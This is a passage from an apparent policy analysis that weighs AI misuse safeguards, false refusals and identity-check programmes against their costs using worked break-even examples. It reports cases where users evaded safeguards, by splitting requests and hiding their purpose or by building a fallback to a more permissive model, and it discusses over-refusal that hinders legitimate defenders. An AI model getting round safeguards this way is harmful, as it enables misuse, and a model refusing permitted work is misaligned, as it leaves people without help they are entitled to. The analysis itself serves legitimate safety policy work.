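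OpenAI's recent reports deal mainly with propaganda and fraud. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Iranian one placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Banning their accounts may have deprived them of little more than clerical help.

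Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents. It covers other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini. According to the news site CyberInsider, Google also drew on investigations of break-ins for the previous edition. One criminal had used AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours. Such investigations start with a victim, so they can uncover attacks made with models that no developer monitors.

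### Why a banned account is not a prevented attack

To estimate how many attacks the bans prevented, an analyst needs to know how many of the banned users would have succeeded, how many of those needed AI, and how many of that group found a substitute. Suppose 10% of the 832 users would have carried out a successful attack if they had kept their accounts, a third of those needed AI to succeed, and half of that third found a substitute. The bans then prevented about 14 attacks. If the shares were instead 2%, a tenth, and nine in ten, the bans prevented about 0.17 attacks. At $1 million per attack, the benefit of the same bans is about $14 million in the first case and $170,000 in the second.

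Bans also often come too late. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, but one of them had already taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In another break-in, the group went from first access to mass theft in hours. A ban can protect such an attacker's next victim, but protecting the current one requires a safeguard that can act during the attack, such as a classifier.

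Some of the help a user gets from a model remains useful after the account is banned. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group split its work across sessions and hid what the software was for. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

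Trends in bans are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the increase. A developer that gets better at finding misuse will report more of it even if the amount stays the same. Ban counts also leave out people whom a safeguard deterred from trying.

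None of these reports gives the share of misuse that developers miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted an investigation of a Cambodian fraud network. Developers could use such leads to estimate their detection rate. If other companies reported 50 malicious accounts and OpenAI had already flagged 30 of them, OpenAI's detection rate would be about 60%, assuming the reported accounts were typical of all malicious accounts.

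Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models during the period, apart from one attempt to copy their abilities. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months. David Stiefel goes further in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, arguing that the risks remain manageable because companies and governments invest in safeguards. The cases are good evidence that people try to misuse AI and that Anthropic catches some of them, but not that it catches most of them, because the company can report only the operations it found.

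Google reported the closest case to a prevented attack. It identified an attacker with working code to exploit a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and believes that AI helped develop the code. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says that its discovery "may have prevented" this. If so, investigators prevented it by finding the code, so the case is not evidence that a model's safeguards stopped anything.

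### What happened to software flaws

Outcome data avoid the problem with ban counts because they measure harm directly. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1.4% of recorded software flaws in 2026, close to the usual share, even though the number of recorded flaws more than doubled.

Because the share of flaws that were exploited stayed stable, the number exploited also more than doubled. The share should have fallen if AI had mainly helped defenders find and fix flaws before anyone could use them, and risen if it had mainly helped attackers. The result is compatible with AI helping both sides, or with attackers having more flaws to choose from.

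The figure is also a count of flaws, not victims, and one exploited flaw might affect a single company or a million. To estimate what safeguards contributed, an analyst would need to know how many of the attacks used AI and what the attackers would have done with unguarded models.

### Where blocked attackers go

The chikungunya case is the most detailed record of displacement so far. The grant application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

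The developer then added a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had described it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Once the fallback existed, further refusals barely inconvenienced the platform's users. One competent programmer had made it easy for dozens of people to switch to another model, which they might not have managed alone.

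The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the bird flu researcher's work, so the researcher spent weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help. If an attacker had a 10% chance of success with the best model, 6% with a weak one and 5% with no AI, blocking the best model would leave the attacker with 60% of the original chance. The displacement term, d, would then be 0.6, even though the block would have removed four of the five percentage points that AI had added.

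Many attackers already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The 2026 report of the same title adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. An attacker with accounts at three companies loses less from one refusal than an attacker who would have to look for an alternative.

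There is also evidence that displacement is incomplete. According to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*, most attackers cannot build their own models and depend on established services. Sellers advertised Xanthorox as a private AI for crime, but it was a combination of commercial and open-source tools.

Criminals also go to considerable trouble to reach the leading models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get into an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt failed. People probably wouldn't take such risks if a free model served them equally well. The trade in stolen access keys is weaker evidence, because a stolen key also provides free computing and makes the attack look like the key owner's work.

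The quality of free alternatives matters more each month. If open-weight models lag by six months, the low end of AISI's 2025 range for cybersecurity, a safeguard on a model released in January would have little effect on access to the same ability after July. The developer could sustain the benefit only by releasing better models that also have safeguards. To use a large open-weight model, an attacker still needs hardware to run it or a hosting company that does not filter requests.

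Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that the gap is smaller still because open-weight models have closed most of their disadvantage in reasoning. He also writes that state-sponsored hackers switched to running models on their own computers after AI companies banned the hackers. He gives no measurements for the first claim and no direct source for the second. Both are plausible, but neither is precise enough to set a value for d.

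Guarded models may be speeding up the spread of unguarded ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of conducting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using them without permission to train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over.

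Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities and gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. If safeguards delay an unguarded copy by several months, they also reduce later losses from people who never use Claude, a benefit that R × L leaves out if L covers only a single year. However, Zhipu also targeted the top model of another US company, so the delay may have been short. Anthropic has a commercial reason to present copying as a safety problem, but the technical point about delay does not depend on its motives.

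Substitutes also include specialised biological models, which work with genetic sequences instead of conversation. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers warn developers often release these models without basic safety assessments.

### Legitimate work stopped in 2026

Fable 5's block on biology questions is the clearest case of a developer correcting its own safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that it diverted 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. If those tests resembled ordinary use, Anthropic had decided it could safely answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests it had been diverting.

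We cannot work out the false refusal rate, f, from this. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 1% of all requests to 0.15%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured cannot be used instead, because it came from classifiers with a much narrower purpose. A useful public record would include the number of blocked requests in each field, the share that reviewers judged harmless, and what the users did next.

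Network defenders also complained about refusals. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in which OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards. Bianco reports that Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate the break-in. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response.

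Bianco calls this kind of obstruction the "safety penalty". He works for Talos, the threat-research arm of Cisco, which sells security products, so his article is a vendor's view. It gives no refusal rates, and he advises security teams to start recording their own. But he is right that a refusal that would be a minor annoyance on a quiet day can do serious damage during a break-in.

He is less convincing when he claims that attackers avoid the penalty entirely. In Anthropic's records, attackers divide up tasks, build fallbacks and settle for weaker models, all of which take time. The penalty may still be smaller for attackers than for defenders, particularly if attackers plan months ahead and defenders have only hours. The difference is worth measuring, because a safeguard that slows defenders more than attackers can increase the total loss.

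Refusals can miss misuse while blocking legitimate requests. The operators of the dating-app network used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. By contrast, a defender who asks about an attack has to mention it, which makes the request look suspicious.

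Safeguards also burden some users whose requests the model never refuses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to look for misuse. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules may have to use another model for that reason alone. The cost formula has no term for this burden, so an analyst would need to add one.

### Three ways to price a false refusal

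The hypothetical classifier used so far blocks 5 million legitimate requests a year, at an assumed loss of $2 each. Analysts can estimate the loss per blocked request, v, in at least three ways.

One way to value a message starts from consumer surplus, the amount by which a service is worth more to people than they pay for it. Economists can estimate this by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up the service for a month. Dividing that amount by the number of messages a person sends in a month gives an average value per message. If someone would need $50 and sends 200 messages a month, the average is 25 cents.

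This probably understates v, since blocked requests tend to be worth more than average ones. But if the survey asks about losing all AI systems, the answer will overstate the harm from a single refusal, because the user can rephrase the question or try another model.

Another way is to price the time a refusal wastes. At $60 an hour, a minute costs $1, so the assumed $2 is equivalent to two minutes. Suppose that 90% of blocked users rephrase their question in a minute, 9% spend ten minutes switching to another model, and 1% do the work by hand in four hours. The average loss is

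0.90 × $1 + 0.09 × $10 + 0.01 × $240 = $4.20

The 1% who do the work by hand account for 57% of this, and a small survey would probably miss them.

The third method values the research that a scientist loses. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a survey by Google and MIT researchers, found that scientists believe AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Over 48 weeks at $60 an hour, seven hours a week come to

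7 × 48 × $60 = $20,160

This is roughly what a scientist would lose in a year without any AI. A scientist refused by one model will usually lose much less, because they can still use other models and use AI for other work. The estimate also relies on people's own impressions of the time they save, and one of the organisations behind the survey sells AI. But an hour of research may be worth far more to society than the scientist's pay, especially if it leads to a treatment sooner.

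An analyst has to know how the scientist uses the model to convert a yearly loss into a value per refusal. A scientist who sends 40 requests on each of 240 working days makes 9,600 requests a year, so the average request is worth about $2.10. This is close to the original assumption, but a refusal that stops an automated analysis halfway through could cost hundreds of times as much.

A lost project belongs in a separate category from a rephrased question. If a refusal leads a researcher to abandon 1,000 hours of work, the lost time is worth $60,000, the same as 60,000 one-minute delays. Even if this happened after one false refusal in 60,000, it would double the average loss per false refusal from $1 to $2. The true loss is smaller if the researcher can reuse some of the work, and larger if nobody else takes up a valuable project.

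### Losses that fall on biologists and defenders

Suppose, as before, that the classifier's false refusals all fall on 50,000 researchers, so that each gets 100 a year. If each refusal takes up two minutes, a researcher loses $200 worth of time a year. If a researcher instead stops using the model for whole areas of work, and so gives up 10% of the time that AI saves, the loss is about $2,000 a year.

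The table shows how the choice of v affects the classifier, which has $10 million in fixed and computing costs and a baseline loss of $200 million. The last row spreads the 10% loss over each researcher's 100 refusals.

| Basis for the estimate | Loss per false refusal | Total yearly cost | Critical risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average message | $0.25 | $11 million | 6% |
| Original assumption | $2 | $20 million | 10% |
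| Time lost, including work done by hand | $4.20 | $31 million | 16% |
| 50,000 researchers lose 10% of AI's time savings | $20.16 | $111 million | 55% |

With a risk reduction of 20%, the classifier passes in the first three cases and clearly fails in the last. It breaks even at a loss of $6 per false refusal, or $600 a year for each researcher. That equals ten hours of a researcher's time, about 3% of what AI saves. People in the field could more easily judge whether they lose more than ten hours a year than how likely an attack is.

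For defenders, the cost of a false refusal also depends on when it happens. If a break-in costs a company $50,000 an hour and a false refusal delays the response by two hours, the company loses $100,000. That equals the cost of 50,000 ordinary false refusals at $2 each, so one such delay in every 50,000 false refusals would roughly double their average cost.

Blocking legitimate users probably harms smaller organisations more. Hugging Face could change models quickly because its business is hosting open-weight models, and Bianco points out that most companies lack that expertise. Large laboratories can also more easily get special access for verified users. A graduate student or a small hospital's security team may have to rely on the public version, so a survey of the developer's largest customers will miss their losses.

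When safeguards block legitimate users, developers bear some of the cost in lost sales, but users who only lose time may keep paying. Employers pay for the extra hours, and patients may wait longer for a treatment without knowing that a refusal contributed to the delay. An analyst who counts losses abroad would also include any ordinary civilian science that ends when Anthropic bans researchers in countries it does not serve, even though those researchers broke the company's rules.

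## Comparable regimes: what identity checks have achieved elsewhere

Identity checks can restore some of the access that biologists and network defenders lose to classifiers, because a developer can answer requests from a known user that it would refuse from a stranger. The largest AI identity-check programmes began only in 2026, too recently to show whether they stop attacks. Banks, chemical sellers and airports have checked their customers for much longer.

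### Bank customers and criminal money

Nearly every country has rules against money laundering that follow 40 recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asks whether these rules are worth what they cost taxpayers.

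Ronald Pol argues in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that anti-money laundering rules reduce criminals' finances by less than 0.1%, though he acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and his findings cannot be definitive. According to the estimates behind this figure, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) also describes the regime as expensive and apparently far from effective, but notes that its effect is hard to measure.

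The share of money intercepted also does not capture deterrence. Some people may never commit a crime because they could not safely spend the proceeds. *Uncomfortable truths?*, an earlier paper in the same debate, uses the interception rate only as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

Break-even analysis can show how much crime the rules would need to deter. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would have to prevent $300 billion of criminal income a year to cover their $300 billion in compliance costs. That is about 9% of the $3.3 trillion that criminals would otherwise make, which is a lot to deter, but an interception rate of 0.1% does not rule it out. The $3 billion seized is a poor measure of the rules' benefit, since seizing money mostly transfers it from criminals to the state or to victims.

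A count of banned AI accounts has the same weakness as a count of seized dollars. Banks and AI developers can also verify a customer's identity more easily than the customer's purpose. A money launderer can open an account for a properly registered company. The users in Anthropic's five biological case studies were working scientists, so checking only their profession would not have stopped them.

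Banks have an easier job than AI companies in two respects. Launderers have to keep moving money, which gives banks repeated chances to notice them, while an attacker may need only a few answers from an AI model and can keep them indefinitely. Banks in most countries also follow similar rules, but a blocked AI user can switch to a model with no identity check. If banks achieve little even with near-universal coverage, a check at one AI company is unlikely to do much on its own against determined professionals. It could still stop impulsive or unskilled attackers, who have no professional help in evading it.

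### Chemicals and synthetic DNA

In 2014 the European Union began restricting sales of concentrated bomb-making chemicals to the public, but allowed member states to license buyers who had a legitimate need. The proposed US programme would have covered only ammonium nitrate.

Scarce data and displacement make it hard to estimate how many bombings such controls prevent, as with other counterterrorism measures. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), Department of Homeland Security staff have proposed using a fault tree to deal with this problem. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways existing security could fail. Experts estimate the chance of each failure, and analysts combine the estimates.

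A fault tree for an AI identity check might start with three ways of getting a verified account. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of passing with forged documents, a 5% chance of stealing an account and a 1% chance of recruiting someone who already has one. If these chances are independent, an attacker who tries all three has about a 15% chance of getting an account. If monitoring then misses half of the misuse, the attacker has about an 8% chance of getting dangerous help. Perfect document checks would lower this only to about 3%, because the attacker could still steal an account or recruit someone who has one.

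Chemical controls work partly because the materials are bulky. A large truck bomb takes tonnes of fertiliser, each bomb needs a new supply, and a seller can notice an unusual order. By contrast, one verified user can send an AI model's answer to a thousand people who haven't passed a check. However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how a customer uses it and withdraw access, whereas a seller loses control of a chemical on delivery. Open-weight models have both weaknesses, since they are easy to copy and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor take them back.

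Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the requested sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to do both, estimates that they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. If attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would cover about 80% of their orders, but an informed attacker would choose a supplier from the other 20%.

False alarms can easily cost more than the screening itself. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year and spends 50 cents checking each one by computer. The software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order costs the company $100 for expert review and the customer $200 in delay. The total is $3.5 million, or $3.50 per order, and $3 million of it comes from false alarms. Halving the false alarm rate would save $1.5 million, three times as much as making the computer check free.

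DNA screening also has an advantage over any check on AI users because it can catch people who never used Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. An attacker who gets help from an unguarded model may still have to order the DNA, unless they have a machine that makes it in their own laboratory.

### Moving scrutiny away from trusted travellers

The best-developed theory of how checking some people can improve protection against everyone else comes from airport security. In a trusted-traveller programme, passengers apply for a background check, and those who pass go through lighter screening. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) models the effect of using the time saved to search other passengers more thoroughly.

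They assumed that screening has diminishing returns. If r is the effort spent on each passenger, the chance of detecting an attacker is

P = 1 − e^(−r)

Suppose ordinary screening catches 60% of attackers. If trusted travellers make half of all trips, and the airport moves half the effort spent on screening them to the public queue, the chance of catching an attacker falls to about 37% in the trusted queue and rises to about 75% in the public queue. If no attacker has trusted status, about 25% of attackers get through instead of 40%, with no increase in total effort.

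Attackers can apply too, which sets a limit on the gain. Let p be the share of trips made by trusted travellers, q the share of attackers who have trusted status, and s the fraction by which the airport cuts screening for trusted travellers. Each trusted traveller frees r × s of effort, which gives everyone in the public queue an extra r × s × p / (1 − p). If M is the share of attackers who got through before the programme, the share who get through afterwards is

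M × [q × e^(r × s) + (1 − q) × e^(−r × s × p / (1 − p))]

The first term rises with the cut, because trusted attackers face less screening, and the second falls, because other attackers face more. For a small cut, the fall outweighs the rise only if q is less than p. **The gain disappears once the probability that an attacker has trusted status reaches the share of trips made by trusted travellers.** Beyond that point, any cut in screening makes security worse, however deep, because the first term rises faster as the cut deepens and the second falls more slowly.

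The shares of attackers and of the public who are approved depend on who applies and how good the background check is. If the check rejects 70% of attackers and 20% of honest applicants, it fails to improve security once attackers apply at about 2.7 times the public's rate. If it rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants, that threshold rises to nine times the public's rate.

The table gives some of the results that Jackson and colleagues calculated for 100 attackers, 20 of whom would get through without the programme.

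| Trips by people who apply | Attackers who apply | Attackers who get through, 70% check | Attackers who get through, 90% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 25% | 25% | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| 25% | 100% | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 0% | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 100% | 19.6 | 13.3 |

These are best cases, because they assume officials choose the ideal cut in screening for each row. In practice, nobody knows how many attackers have applied, and in some cases too large a cut would let more attackers through than having no programme. The model also assumes attackers keep trying to board, even if the public queue becomes much harder to pass.

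Terrorists might also trick or force a trusted traveller into carrying a weapon, so Jackson and colleagues never cut screening by more than 75%. A traveller might turn to terrorism after passing the check. One or two extra checks a year would shorten the time such a person has to act, but could double or triple the cost per member.

RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) concluded that trusted-traveller programmes are attractive if many people join and airports use the saved effort to screen other passengers. A later analysis of the US PreCheck programme, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016), found that PreCheck increased risk reduction by perhaps up to 1% under most realistic assumptions and decreased risk reduction by about 0.1% under the worst assumptions. The analysis described the savings in passengers' time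 as very substantial.

A break-even calculation with the RAND figures also suggests that convenience matters more than security. Frequent flyers take so many trips that only 2.4 to 4 million people would have to join for trusted travellers to make up a quarter of trips. At $100 each, their checks would cost $240 million to $400 million a year. If those checks were as good as the 90% check in the table, and a quarter of attackers applied, the programme would stop 4.6 more of every 100 attackers. At $1 billion per airliner, it would break even on security alone at five to nine attempted attacks a year, far more than the United States experiences. Passengers may be willing to pay part of the cost to avoid queues. In one airport survey, they were willing to pay an average of $37 a year.

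### The same condition for AI users

Verified AI users also gain mainly convenience, because fewer of their legitimate requests are refused. A developer can answer their requests while still refusing the same requests from unverified users. It might even make its classifier stricter for unverified users, since fewer of the people wrongly blocked would be specialists with urgent work.

Suppose a kind of request is so risky that the developer refuses it from everyone. Let v again be the loss from one false refusal and h the expected harm from answering one harmful request, after allowing for displacement. If p is now the share of legitimate requests that come from verified users, and q the share of harmful ones, answering verified users is worthwhile when

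q / p < (v / h) × (legitimate requests / harmful requests)

For example, if a false refusal costs $5, a harmful answer adds $50,000 of expected harm, and there are two harmful requests for every 10,000 legitimate ones, the right side is 0.5. If half of the legitimate requests come from verified users, the programme is worthwhile as long as less than a quarter of the harmful requests do. If 10% of the harmful requests come from verified users, honest users gain $25,000 and expected harm rises by $10,000 for every 10,000 legitimate requests, before the cost of the checks.

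For the airport, q had to be less than p. Here q must be less than half of p, because the requests were dangerous enough to justify refusing everyone. More dangerous requests require a better identity check.

### Trusted access in late 2026

OpenAI started its *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme in February 2026 to reduce friction for defenders. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that it should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and automated identity checks would be fairer than case-by-case decisions.

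The programme's effect on refusals depends heavily on the level of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or combining several flaws into one attack:

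| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. Blue may help more with the ordinary defensive work OpenAI recommends it for, but the test did not cover that. The test also measured only whether a model responded, not how useful its answers were. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) independently confirms that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

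The jump to 95% also shows how much an attacker could gain from a Red account. In the airport model, a trusted attacker still faces at least a quarter of the normal screening. A verified attacker who gets a model with few refusals can succeed only if monitoring and account security fail.

Anthropic publishes more detail about who can join and how long approval takes. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers:

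| Tier | Who can apply | Target decision time | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do defensive security work | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government | Up to 25 |

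These limits apply to each organisation and do not indicate how many organisations Anthropic has admitted. Even the highest tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

OpenAI has separate biology programmes for its general and specialised models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe their research and verify their identity. Its terms include insider-risk controls, a named person responsible for monitoring access, and notice of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Customers other than exempt government bodies must also compensate OpenAI for third-party claims if someone uses their access in violation of the terms.

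That last term shifts part of the expected loss to the organisation best able to supervise its staff, which should encourage it to be careful. But the threat of liability has a limited effect on a small laboratory, which could not pay for a serious outbreak. A larger institution with more to lose might decide not to apply.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to its specialised biological models. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research gives a limited set of approved organisations access to the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research.

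### Delay, privacy and exclusion

The savings from fewer false refusals can exceed the cost of checking people. The hypothetical identity check described earlier would cost $2.5 million a year, including $1 million in losses to people who go without access. If it eliminated 80% of the classifier's $10 million in yearly false-refusal losses, it would save $8 million, a net gain of $5.5 million. It would still break even if verified attackers reduced the classifier's $40 million yearly benefit by about 14%.

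For most researchers, a short wait costs little. If refusals cost a researcher about $2,000 a year, as in the earlier example, a two-week wait for review costs about $84. A programme that approves everyone eligible in a month may therefore be better than one that decides in a day but wrongly rejects many applicants.

Even Anthropic's two-day target is too slow for a company that applies after an attack has begun, so defenders need to enrol in advance. Those with no full-time security staff are the least likely to have done so.

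Users also give up some privacy to be verified. Individual applicants to Anthropic's programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company generally keeps data on members' use of the models to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations' internal work. OpenAI may limit access to its permissive models for customers who do not let it keep their data.

Small organisations have more difficulty proving they are legitimate. An established testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work. A new firm cannot meet the registration requirement. Independent researchers, however skilled, can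 apply only for Defense Access.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the programme's page, said the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and expected approved users to still be blocked on some legitimate work. An analyst should therefore not assume that verification reduces a user's false refusal rate to zero.

Foreign laboratories face further barriers. At launch, GPT-Rosalind was available only to vetted business customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI has since added an academic plan, but only laboratories at US universities can apply. A scientist studying an outbreak in another country may need the model more than many approved users do and still be ineligible for the academic plan.

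Letting a trusted person vouch for others can reduce the burden of identity checks. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan in which the verified head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution can add the lab's other researchers. If a similar arrangement gave access to riskier capabilities, one check could cover ten people, but the developer would know less about the nine it had not checked.

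### Releasing the strongest models in stages

Developers also use identity checks to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company put the model's successor into security products in August. By October, Anthropic had opened newer Mythos models to the members of its verification programme.

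OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI released it first to organisations in the Daybreak programme and then to paying users, but only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

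A head start is valuable only if defenders use it. If 40 organisations repair software that millions of others also run, they protect those users too, but if they repair only their own systems, everyone else is just as exposed when attackers catch up. Because repairs remain in place, an identity check can be worthwhile even if it fails after six months.

Anthropic's security products reduce the need to trust each user by limiting what the user receives. A customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot instruct the model to write an attack. Some risk remains because a description of a flaw can help someone exploit it. The products are meant for code that customers own, so their safety depends partly on whether Anthropic can tell when a customer submits someone else's code.

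### Customer checks by cloud providers

None of these programmes affects an attacker who uses an open-weight model. But large models need powerful computers, which many people rent from cloud companies. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. Identity checks by cloud providers could cover many models at once, including ones whose developers have no safeguards.

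The cost would also be spread over many customers who have nothing to do with AI. Checking 10 million foreign accounts at $5 each would cost $50 million. If attackers who rented American computers would otherwise cause $500 million in losses a year, the checks would have to prevent 10% of those losses to break even. Foreign attackers could make this harder by renting from a provider in another country or using a stolen American identity.

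The rule would also work better against large projects than small ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which a cloud provider would almost certainly notice, but running a finished model may take only one machine for an afternoon. Once a dangerous model is small enough to run on a laptop, an attacker does not need a cloud provider at all.

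## Expert forecasts: the likelihood of attacks and the effect of safeguards

No AI-assisted pandemic has occurred, so researchers can't calculate the frequency of such events from past cases, and trials cover only part of the work an attacker would have to do. Researchers therefore ask experts for probabilities, which can be used to estimate the baseline loss, L. In some surveys, they also ask how much safeguards would reduce L.

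### A survey on human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) conducted in 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) FRI questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

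FRI asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if companies and governments took certain precautions. The median expert's answers were:

| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
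| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast of 1.5%, five times their baseline, therefore applied to AI that already existed.

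The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports the rise to 1.5% and then the fall to 0.4%, but these belong to different scenarios. The fall starts from 1.25%, so the precautions remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the risk that AI added.

Those figures cannot serve as R for a classifier, because they reflect a whole package of precautions. Leading developers would have to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure does not separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of DNA screening. Suppose that either half of the package alone would lower the risk to 0.5%. Introducing the AI safeguards first would then lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points, but introducing them after DNA screening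 would lower it by only 0.1. The ban on open weights also removes many of the models a blocked attacker could turn to, which one company's classifier cannot do.

If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the 0.85-point drop would be worth about $12 billion a year at the official US value of a life. The package would at least break even if it cost no more than that, counting every developer's safeguards, the DNA screening, and the loss of open-weight versions of leading models.

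### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

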